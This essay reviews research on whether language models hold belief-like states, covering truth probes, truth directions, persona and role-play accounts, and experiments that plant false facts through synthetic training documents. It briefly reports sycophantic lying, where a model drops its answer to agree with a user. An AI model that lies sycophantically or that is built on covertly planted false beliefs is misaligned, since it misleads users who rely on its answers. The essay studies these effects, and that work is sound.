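In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained a network on the output of a process with three hidden states. An observer's estimate of the current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the estimates this process can produce form a fractal. The researchers found the same fractal in the network's activations using only a linear projection. The match was closer when the loss was lower, which is some evidence that training favoured the pattern because it helped prediction. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how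 a network could build such estimates through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Researchers in this field call the estimates "belief states", but they mean only a set of probabilities. Whether a network holds them as beliefs in the philosophers' sense is a separate question. Unlike Othello-GPT's representation of the board, these estimates can be wrong even when they are the best possible ones given the tokens. For example, the machine may be in state B after printing "a" twice.

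The comparison with human writing is less straightforward because the machine prints letters directly from its state, whereas a person writes about the world according to their own beliefs and aims. The hidden state that best predicts the next word therefore includes what the author believes and wants to say.

### Truth as a property of the passage

Some authors make more mistakes than others, so estimating a passage's overall accuracy can help a model predict its text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*, which holds that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A network that represented the first statement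 as false could better predict the second.

To check whether falsehoods cluster, the team used articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened, certainly did not happen, or was less definite. Among the certain cases, 2.1 per cent of events were marked "certainly false". If those events were scattered at random, about 0.044 per cent of pairs from the same article would both be certainly false. The actual figure was 0.09 per cent, about twice as high.

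However, this check shows that events which didn't happen tend to be mentioned together, not that false statements tend to appear together. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-Fact*, told the annotators to judge events from the text alone. If an article correctly reports that a bomb did not explode, the explosion counts as "certainly false" although the sentence is true. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took the documents from Wikipedia, not from news articles as Ravfogel and colleagues say. Plain falsehoods are presumably uncommon on Wikipedia. The hypothesis is still plausible, because a careless author will probably make more than one mistake.

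The team then worked out what a network would gain if the hypothesis were true. Their artificial passages have four tokens,

x y x′ y′

where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are answers, such as "Paris" and "British". In a share ρ of the passages, both answers are correct. In the rest, a program picks both answers at random.

Suppose there are 512 possible answers and ρ is 0.5. A network that has memorised the correct answers but ignores the first pair should give the correct second answer a probability of about a half, and spread the other half over all 512. Its loss is then about 1 bit on a true passage and 10 bits on a false one, an average of 5.5. Now suppose the network checks whether the first answer is correct. If it is, the passage is almost certainly true, since a random answer is correct only one time in 512. The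 network can then predict the second answer with near certainty, at a loss of about 0. If the first answer is wrong, the network should spread its probability evenly, at a loss of 9 bits. This lowers the average to 4.5 bits, a saving of 1 bit.

As the number of possible answers grows, the saving approaches the *binary entropy* of ρ:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, 0.72 bits when it is 0.8, and 0.08 bits when it is 0.99. Knowing whether a passage is true is most useful when true and false passages are equally common. If nearly every passage is true, a network that treats them all as true will rarely make worse predictions as a result.

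### Comparing a statement with memory

Even the small improvement in prediction at 0.99 was enough for a network to learn to distinguish true passages from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on such passages, with 512 subjects and 512 answers. Within 1,000 batches, it had memorised the correct answers and was predicting them in both true and false passages. A linear difference between true and false passages appeared in its activations only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million passages. At about the same time, the network began to assign less probability to the correct second answer when the first had been wrong.

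The delay makes sense because a network must store an answer before it can compare a statement with it. The team saw how this comparison works in a simplified version of the network. The subject "the capital of France" adds a pattern of activity for "Paris", and the word "Paris" in the passage subtracts a similar pattern, so the two largely cancel out. If the passage has "Rome" instead, the patterns differ and part of each remains.

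The network then *normalises* its activations, rescaling them together to a standard length. For example, the pattern for the correct second answer might have length 1. After a true statement, little else remains, so rescaling leaves the pattern at about 1. After a false statement, two unrelated patterns of length 1 might also remain, making the total length √3, so rescaling shrinks the pattern for the second answer to about 0.58. The network's prediction becomes less confident without any separate rule for falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, without normalisation, no linear probe in this simplified network could separate all the true statements from the false ones at the first answer.

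This is unusually good evidence about why a truth-related state exists, because the researchers could vary how much the state helped the network. When they trained all parts of the network, its internal states came to differ between true and false passages even when 99.9 per cent of the training passages were true, though this took longer. The difference did not emerge when every passage was true and checking the first answer was useless. In the simplified network, the difference appeared even with no false passages in training. Telling true from false could not have reduced the loss there, so the difference was a by-product of how the network stored and combined answers. Two networks can therefore have much the same truth direction even if only one has it because it helps prediction.

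A truth direction is a direction in a network's activations along which true and false statements separate. In this experiment, "true" means matching a subject's one correct answer, which is also by far its most frequent answer in training. The network compares a passage with that most frequent answer. If most authors wrote that the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon, the same mechanism would treat the myth as correct and the correction as a sign of an unreliable passage. Training selected only a check for agreement with the usual answer, because the usual answer and the correct one never differed in the data.

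The team looked for similar behaviour in language models trained on ordinary text. Llama-3-8B gave the correct last word of a factual sentence about 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the average difference between its activations for true and false statements made the correct word more likely again, even after false sentences. This fits the hypothesis, though false sentences might also lower the probability simply because they are unusual.

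They also examined Pythia-6.9B, whose developers have published copies of it from different stages of training. By step 3,000, the model could complete 24 per cent of the facts they tested, and a probe for whether the surrounding sentences were true scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the end of training, the figures were 88 per cent and 0.83. The gap between the model's confidence after true sentences and after false ones kept growing even once it had learned most of the facts. But the truth signal built up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no evidence that normalisation created it. Large models may therefore have similar states for other reasons.

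### When mistakes cancel out

Giving the usual answer can be a surprisingly good way to find the right one. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict moves in online chess games, using only games by players rated up to a set limit. The networks reached a rating of about 1,500 both when the limit was 1,000 and when it was 1,300.

They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how a program picks from a model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model gives it. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely one. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players find the best move, and the others are evenly split between six bad ones. A model that imitates these players exactly will also find the best move 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but almost every time near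 0, because picking the most likely move is in effect taking a vote among the players.

Zhang and colleagues proved that an imitator that exactly matches the average of its sources can't do better than the best source unless its temperature is lowered. Their proof assumes that each source is equally likely to have produced any example. They also found that the network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players, probably because stronger players' moves vary less, leaving fewer mistakes to cancel out.

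Training selected these networks for matching what players did, not for making good moves, and the improvement came from the low temperature that people chose afterwards. A low temperature also makes shared mistakes more frequent. If most players fall into the same trap, the network will fall into it every time, just as a model that gave the Great Wall myth a probability of 70 per cent would repeat it almost every time at a low temperature.

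In chess, the best move often prevailed because it was the most popular. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) removed that advantage by including each of 5,000 mathematical problems twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the mistakes were random. In another, a single false rule for each type of problem generated all the wrong solutions.

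Comparing the correct solution with a single mistake can make a network seem to prefer correct solutions when it does not. Suppose a mistake can take ten forms, and a network gives 50 per cent of its probability to the correct solution and 5 per cent to each mistake. The correct solution is ten times as probable as any single mistake, although the network gives equal total probability to correct and wrong solutions. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the possible mistakes together, so that a network that merely matched the training frequencies would score 50 per cent.

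A network with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution to random mistakes 59 per cent of the time, while smaller networks showed no preference for it. Comparing the correct solution with just one mistake would have made the preference look much stronger, at 87 per cent. No network of any size preferred the correct solution to those that followed the consistent false rules, with scores ranging from 43.5 to 48.8 per cent. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50 per cent to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

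Networks with 418 million to 3 billion parameters gave a similar result. The correct solution scored about 55 per cent when the mistakes were chosen at random, but about 43 per cent when they followed a pattern that the network could learn. In a separate experiment, however, the correct solution scored 55.6 per cent against one simple false rule, an exception that Krestnikov cannot fully explain.

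These tests measure only what networks predict, so they don't show which inner states training preserved. But they make it hard to argue that prediction favours truth as such. A correct rule helps a network work out the solution from the problem, and a consistently applied false rule can do the same. Truth has an advantage where people's mistakes are scattered, as they might be in hurried arithmetic. It lacks that advantage over a myth that everyone learned from the same book, because the myth is as consistent as Krestnikov's false rules.

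### Learning which sources to rely on

A network doesn't have to weight every author equally. In the earlier example, a careful quarter of authors rarely repeated the Great Wall myth, while the careless majority usually did. On those figures, someone who writes "invisible" has a 75 per cent chance of being careful, compared with about 4 per cent for someone who writes "visible". If careful authors also tend to be right about other things, a network could reduce its loss by grouping "invisible" with correct statements on other subjects. Co-occurrence could then favour a true answer that most people reject. The network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained did not have to learn this, because the correct answers in its data were always the most frequent.

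*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been useful before. In the training data, meaningless aliases replaced the names of famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some documents defined an alias, and others contained questions and answers about it, such as "What did xyz do? Queen." Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which named its source. Definitions from one source always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, while definitions from the other never did.

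The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without any questions. When they later asked about the new aliases, the model's answers agreed more often with the definitions from the reliable source. Nothing in this second stage rewarded that preference, so it must have come from the first stage, when using the reliable definitions had helped the model predict answers. The effect was small but consistent, and it was stronger in larger models.

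In another version, the better source was right only 95 per cent of the time, and its occasional false definitions influenced the model more than the other source's occasional true ones. A reader who trusted a good newspaper would make the same kind of mistake when it printed something false.

It is less clear that the model has an inner state with the function of tracking reliability. In the main experiment, when the model was answering a question about an alias, a probe of the model's activations could not identify which source had defined the alias. The researchers suggest that the first stage may instead have changed the weights so that further training on the reliable source's definitions affects answers more. On one test, the model learned more from a third source it had never encountered before than from the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

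In the experiment, a source counts as reliable if it helps to predict other documents. That is a better standard than popularity, because a source that contradicts the majority about the Great Wall can still help to predict documents on many other subjects. But correcting the myth would not make the source count as more reliable unless other documents supported the correction.

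## What measurements show about belief-like states

Researchers train small networks many times on slightly different text, but large language models cost too much to train this way. Most researchers therefore study models that have already been trained. They look for activations that differ between true and false statements, alter those activations to see what happens, or train a model a little further on invented facts.

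### How a probe works

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical procedure. They give a model statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record its activations at one layer when it reaches the full stop. Information from the whole sentence can have reached that position by then. They subtract the average activation and train a probe of the form

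p(true) = σ(w · h)

Here h is the resulting list of numbers, and w is an equally long list of weights. The probe multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products, and uses the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to turn the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The language model's own weights don't change.

Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they tested, has 4,096 numbers in h. Suppose h had only two, and training the probe gave w = (2, −1). A statement with h = (1.5, 0.5) has a total of 2.5, so p is about 0.92. One with h = (−1, 0.5) has a total of −2.5, so p is about 0.08. The truth direction is the direction of w.

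The researchers then test the probe on new statements. A common score is the *AUROC*, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

A probe could do well just because the true and false statements use different words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this for a 2023 study in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found truth directions in language models. Classifiers that saw only the wording of the statements did little better than chance on most of the study's datasets. After training on comparisons between numbers, such a classifier was right about the meanings of Spanish words 49 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the probes.

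The probes did much worse when trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" statements. The wording classifier got every one of these wrong. The probe for a 13-billion-parameter model got 7 per cent right, and the probe for a 70-billion-parameter model got 55 per cent. A probe would fail this way if it had learned to label a statement true whenever the first number was larger. The activations contain information about truth that the wording alone does not, but a particular probe may detect something other than truth.

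Even a perfectly accurate probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe extracts. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking her uncle, who is always wrong, and reversing his answer. Her forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on him, but he doesn't believe them and buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe learns to extract whatever helps it match the labels, even if the model's later layers ignore it.

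Researchers often use probes to find promising layers or components and then intervene on them, according to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). For example, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true and shifted its activations along the truth direction to see whether its answer changed.

### From information to belief

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern to perform its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

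Herrmann and Levinstein adapt these ideas to belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They propose four conditions, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, given its training.
- *Coherence*: the state treats statements with the same meaning alike, and gives consistent verdicts on negations and combinations of statements.
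- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what it writes.

To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model what to carry in the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood made it recommend a newspaper, this would suggest that the model relied on that representation. Such a test goes beyond asking the model whether the statement is true, because people use their beliefs for more than answering questions about them.

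Use is also the condition most relevant to selected-effect functions. A state that never influenced a model's predictions could not have reduced its loss, so training could not have kept the state for that effect. But a state the model uses now may have formed as a by-product, so use alone is not enough to give it a function.

Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's belief-like states to be accurate because they want its beliefs to explain its success. On a historical theory of function, however, a state can have a truth-directed function even if it is usually false. A beaver's tail splash, for example, has the function of signaling danger even though most splashes are false alarms.

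Harding's condition about misrepresentation is more important here. Herrmann and Levinstein think it adds nothing to their own list, because a model that represents truth can assign a statement the wrong truth value. That is reasonable once we know that the state represents truth. But if the state represents what most people say, a model that marks the myth about the Great Wall as "true" has not misrepresented anything. Whether a wrong verdict is a misrepresentation depends on what the state represents, which a theory of function is supposed to settle.

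Coherence and uniformity are only indirect evidence about function. A network might track capitals with one mechanism and sums with another, each with its own truth-directed function. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, since it lets researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer. But a single state that helped with many subjects would be harder to explain as a record of stock phrases.

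A state that meets all four conditions might still not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point to what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls *acceptance*. A builder who doubts that a beam is rotten may accept that it is, and replace it, because a collapse would be so dangerous. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to be fairly coherent, but it depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, we could change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same. Friedman and Duede argue that ordinary probes are too crude to distinguish the two, and recommend studying how models behave across many situations.

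### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training data, and the probes did well. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and their probes classified between 69 and 97 per cent of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer.

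They then added negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained only on affirmative statements had correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of the scientific facts, but they correctly classified only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding negated versions of the original facts and 550 negated, labelled statements about companies to the training data raised the figure to between 53 and 60 per cent.

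Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, uses pairs of statements that contradict each other, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If p⁺ is the probe's output for the affirmative statement and p⁻ its output for the negation, the loss for the pair is

L = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second term discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The loss is 0.25 if the probe gives both statements 0.5, but 0.0025 if it gives them 0.05 and 0.95.

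The loss would be the same if the probe gave 0.95 to "The earth is flat" and 0.05 to its negation, because the formula doesn't depend on which statement is true. Researchers have to decide afterwards which end of the scale means "true", so they can always get at least half the answers right. A probe can also reach zero loss by giving 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negation.

Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to hide which statements were negations, and often reported accuracies above 80 per cent. Accuracy was 62.1 per cent on GPT-J, the only model they tested that has the design most chatbots use. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple statements and their negations in LLaMA 30b, the probes achieved a low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. The probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not", and at one layer their average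 score was 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negations.

### True or commonly believed

Better data can teach a probe to handle negation, but it is harder to make sure that the probe has found truth and not common belief. Researchers must know that a statement is true to label it as true, so they choose settled facts, which most people who have considered them believe. On such a dataset, a probe that detects whether people believe a statement can score as well as one that detects whether it is true. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would also fit the labels, such as being easy to verify online or appearing in textbooks.

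Faulty labels make the problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's data includes, as a "true" statement, that humans have five senses. That claim appears in textbooks, but the number depends on how one counts. A probe that detected what textbooks contain would match the label better than one that detected the truth.

Contrast-consistent search doesn't solve this problem, even though it uses no labels. The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 whether the claim is "the earth is flat" or "most people believe that the earth is flat", so consistency doesn't determine which of these claims the activations represent.

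Researchers can rule out some alternatives by adding popular myths to the test. If a state marks "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" as false although most of the training text affirms it, the state isn't tracking majority opinion. It might still be tracking expert opinion, which the test can't distinguish from truth when researchers rely on experts to label the statements. In 1950, biologists thought human cells had 48 chromosomes, so a researcher would have labelled "Human cells have 46 chromosomes" as false and preferred a probe that detected biologists' opinion to one that detected the truth.

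### Truth directions in recent models

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. They probed the list of numbers that each layer revises and the outputs of single *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. Large models distinguished strongly between true and false statements, but their coherence was only moderate. Shifting their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, and the results were especially encouraging for single heads.

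Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes such as belief on some philosophical accounts, including "minimal functionalism". This kind of functionalism identifies a mental state by the role it currently plays, so it is closer to Cummins's idea of function than to Millikan's. A selected-effect theorist could accept all these measurements and still ask why training produced those heads.

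Whether a truth probe fails on negated sentences depends partly on which layer of the model it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from the fourth layer. But from there to the tenth layer, it almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. This would be expected if the early layers represented only whether Paris and France belong together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negations. Depth can't fully explain the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023, since they used late layers, though of a different model.

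Probes did worse on harder statements. One task was to judge claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The information was present, but along a different direction from the one that worked for shorter lists. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did badly on sums with two or three.

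Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also changed the truth direction, making it nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question. But with the question included, probes trained on one-step and two-step sums worked almost perfectly on simple facts. Perhaps the model computes a more general signal of truth when it has to judge whether a statement is correct. That would fit a consumer-based theory, since the later layers need such a signal to produce an answer. But these models may have learned to compute it during post-training, which they had all been through.

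In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared how Llama-3.3-70B represents truth in definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. Probes trained on one of these generally worked on the other four. The result for fiction makes it harder to call these states beliefs. The same direction can mark both "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although readers who accept the second sentence don't normally believe that Frodo existed. The direction may represent that a statement is correct for its subject, without showing whether the model takes the statement to describe the real world.

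Those probes mostly failed to detect *sycophantic lying*, in which a model gives up its original answer to agree with a user (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on every kind of data together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that earlier researchers who disagreed with one another may each have found some of these directions.

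A model may not use a general direction even if researchers can find one in its activations. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of a smaller Llama model while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong one. Shifts along specialised directions raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while shifts along the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specialised ones, and that only the specialised ones affect the output.

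These results are compatible with Mendozza and Søgaard's finding that steering reliably changes behaviour, because steering can do this without improving performance. A stronger test of use would check whether making a state more accurate improves the model's performance across a range of tasks, and whether making it less accurate reduces performance.

### When the context changes the verdict

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes to tell factual answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. After that, false answers to new science questions scored higher on the probes' "factual" direction than true ones. The probes had apparently detected something closer to whether an answer was appropriate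 at that point in the conversation than whether it was true.

The researchers tried to correct this by including opposite-day examples in the probe's training, which forced it to find a direction that stayed the same when the expected answers were reversed. They then replayed a conversation in which a model had come to describe itself as a god. The new direction still worked for general science questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation. A story openly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

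A believer should change some verdicts in response to new information. Someone who learns that a bridge has closed, for example, should stop believing that it is open. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) studies how truth directions respond when a premise comes before the statement being judged, and reports that these directions have a causal role in the model's inferences. But being told that it is opposite day is not evidence about science, so a state that reverses in response is more like acceptance or pretence than belief. It could also represent what a character in the conversation believes, which raises the separate question of whose belief it is.

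Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be during a conversation. The experiments with Gemma suggest that a test of belief needs some standard of stability, and that evidence should be able to change a state more easily than a game can.

### Planting false facts

Training a model on false documents lets researchers study a belief-like state whose origin is known. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. For each claim, they had a language model write many kinds of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the claim was true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, with the same kind of loss as in pre-training.

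The model also used the claim in other tasks. It chose the higher temperature when writing software for an oven, and the claim affected its estimates of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Warning the model that it had just learned something false, and telling it to rely on common sense, made a small difference. It often defended the false claim in debates with another model that pointed out contradictions. Giving a different model more time to reason didn't reliably help either. In one case, that model noted that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

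Slocum and colleagues compared this with telling a model the false claim in its instructions. The instructed model also used the claim in its work but often abandoned it under pressure. An ordinary truth probe usually marked the claim as true in both cases. This supports Friedman and Duede's warning, because the probe gave similar results whether a model kept the claim under pressure or was merely following its instructions.

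A more demanding probe could sometimes tell the planted claims from real facts. The researchers planted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained probes to separate true from false, testing each probe on a claim left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended and three out of five about recent events before then. Even a successful detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

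The least plausible claims were the hardest to train into a model. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. One explanation is that the true law is connected with so much else in the network that a few thousand documents can't replace it everywhere. This would fit the idea that training favours states that help with many predictions. But the correct law had also appeared very often in the training data, and repetition alone might make it just as hard to replace.

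Like a popular myth, the planted claim about cakes took hold even though it was false. Training strengthened it because it matched the documents. So a state can guide a model's work, survive argument and be classified as true by a probe even if training never reinforced it for being true.

A defender of truth-directed functions can reply that people can be misled in the same way. Someone who read thousands of forged cookery books would also come to believe that the higher temperature is correct, and her belief would be false because the mechanism that formed it has the function of producing true beliefs. The model's state might count as a false belief for the same reason. But this reply requires that pre-training shaped a general mechanism for storing claims, and did so because the stored claims were often true. Unless the model already has such a mechanism, planting a falsehood in it does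 not show that it can be misled.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that separates the symptoms of belief from this kind of history even more clearly. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about many false facts, putting each fact in a special tag before its document. They wanted the model to treat any new claim in the tag as though it had learned the claim in pre-training. The model came close to one trained separately on the claim on some tests but fell short on others, and the effect grew with the number of facts in training. The training rewarded agreement with the tag, so if it created a mechanism with a function, that function was presumably to follow the tag, even if the results resembled beliefs.

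### What could reveal a selection history

The recent experiments with Llama and Gemma mostly used post-trained models, so they can't show whether pre-training selected for truth. Several of the earlier studies, including the one by Levinstein and Herrmann, used base models, but their probes measured only what information the activations carried. Ying and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but only 0.62 after post-training. So post-training can change how a model represents truth, and a state in a finished chatbot may have acquired its present role in either stage of training.

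Evidence about pre-training would have to come from the task it rewarded, which is predicting text. Researchers could remove a candidate state from a base model and measure how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. The most useful passages would be those containing a popular but false claim, especially the replies and corrections that follow it. If removing the state made the corrections harder to predict, and the state matched the facts rather than the majority view, that would favour a truth-directed function. It would count against such a function if the state matched the majority view or if removing it made no difference.

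Comparing copies of a model saved at different stages of training could show whether the state appeared at about the time it began to improve predictions. Timing is weak evidence on its own, because many things improve together during training. Varying the training itself, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with their small networks, would give stronger evidence. Intervening on a finished model shows what a state does now, but the state could still have formed as a by-product, as the truth direction did in one of those networks.

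Researchers could adapt Slocum and colleagues' method for a cheaper experiment. They could invent an island where most documents say that the ferry docks in the north, but the timetables and travel diaries make sense only if it docks in the south. They could then train one copy of a model on all the documents and another without the timetables and diaries. If only the first copy came to represent the ferry as docking in the south, and used that representation to predict the diaries, then training would have favoured the fact over the popular claim because the fact helped the model predict text. Both copies would start from a model already trained on many texts about ferries, so the result would show what further training can select for, but not how the original model acquired its beliefs about real harbours, if it has any.

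## Whether the beliefs belong to the system or to the speakers it imitates

To imitate a flat-earther, a network needs some state that represents the idea that the Earth is flat. A novelist writing a flat-earther's lines also needs to have this idea in mind, but that doesn't mean she believes it. So when researchers find a state that guides what a model writes, it might be the model's own belief or only part of its representation of the speaker it is imitating.

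### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. A-authors believe one list of statements, B-authors believe another, and O-authors believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article is a string of ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network to predict them.

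The articles the network then wrote contradicted one another, but 31 per cent fitted an A-author and 33 per cent a B-author. The remaining 36 per cent mixed the lists as an O-author would, whereas a network that ignored authorship would have mixed them nearly every time. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token of an article identified which kind of author had written it with 98 per cent accuracy.

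That may be as good as anyone could do. Suppose that each token is one statement, and that the lists are equally long and don't overlap. A careful reader could mistake the author's kind only if an O-author's first five statements all came from the same list, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. Since a third of the authors are O-authors, the best possible reader would misjudge 1 article in 48, or about 2 per cent.

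The network also used this information. When Andreas started it off with the average activations from A-authors' articles, 89 per cent of what it wrote was A-type.

Andreas argues that larger models likewise infer some of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote a passage, and that these inferences affect what the models write next. In one experiment, Belinda Li and colleagues edited a model's representation of a beaker in a laboratory procedure to mark it as empty. The model then never wrote an instruction to pour it out. In another, Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked a model questions that people often get wrong. It answered about 38 per cent truthfully after an ordinary prompt, and 58 per cent after a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith".

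A good predictor has to model false beliefs as well. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story about Pat, who is watching someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If the story made Pat a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. If Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect and explained why. To write that second continuation, the model needed to represent both Pat's mistaken belief and the correct physics.

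Andreas nevertheless thinks that a network trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs has no beliefs as a whole, and that beliefs exist only for the individual speakers it models in a given context. This is convincing for the encyclopedia, where information about which list was true would not have improved the network's predictions. In Pat's story, however, information about the physics helped it predict what the narrator would say.

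### Truthful and untruthful camps

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that networks sort speakers into groups. If truthful writers resemble one another in style and in the facts they accept, a network can learn to recognise them as a group and predict what a new member will say on other subjects.

They tested this on Alpaca, an early model trained to follow instructions. A probe of Alpaca's activations as it read a question could predict somewhat better than chance whether its answer would be true. Training Alpaca on true answers to some questions then raised the share of true answers to unrelated questions from 39 to 74 per cent. Training it on false answers instead lowered the share to 10 per cent. Nobody can infer whether a day's weather reveals the climate from the fact that blood type doesn't affect personality,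 so the training may have changed the kind of speaker that Alpaca imitated.

A simpler explanation is that Alpaca could have improved by learning to say "no", because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of common misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers still lowered it to 31 per cent.

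The team also trained small networks on invented arithmetic. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. When some speakers mostly used the true meanings and others mostly the false ones, probes could predict whether the network's answer would be true, even for operators left out of the probes' training. They were less reliable when each speaker was truthful about different operators. In a related experiment, the network's activations contained both the true and the false answer just before it replied, whichever kind of speaker it was imitating.

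But the true meaning was picked at random, so the network would have learned the same thing with the labels swapped. It had learned to recognise two camps, and nothing in its training distinguished one as truthful. A network would favour the truth only if something else led it to treat the camps differently, such as the success of one camp's predictions.

### Role-play all the way down

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) deny that a chatbot literally has beliefs. A chatbot's hidden instructions describe a character and give some sample dialogue, like the opening of a play, and the model continues in that character's voice. In their view, the model can play a character who has beliefs, but it has no "true authentic voice" of its own.

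Shanahan and his co-authors compare the model to an improviser who hasn't settled on a part. Suppose a chatbot plays Twenty Questions and says it has thought of an object. At the end it names one that fits all its answers, but if the user regenerates that last reply, it may name a different one, because it had never chosen an object. They think a model likewise keeps many possible characters open, and that the conversation gradually rules some of them out.

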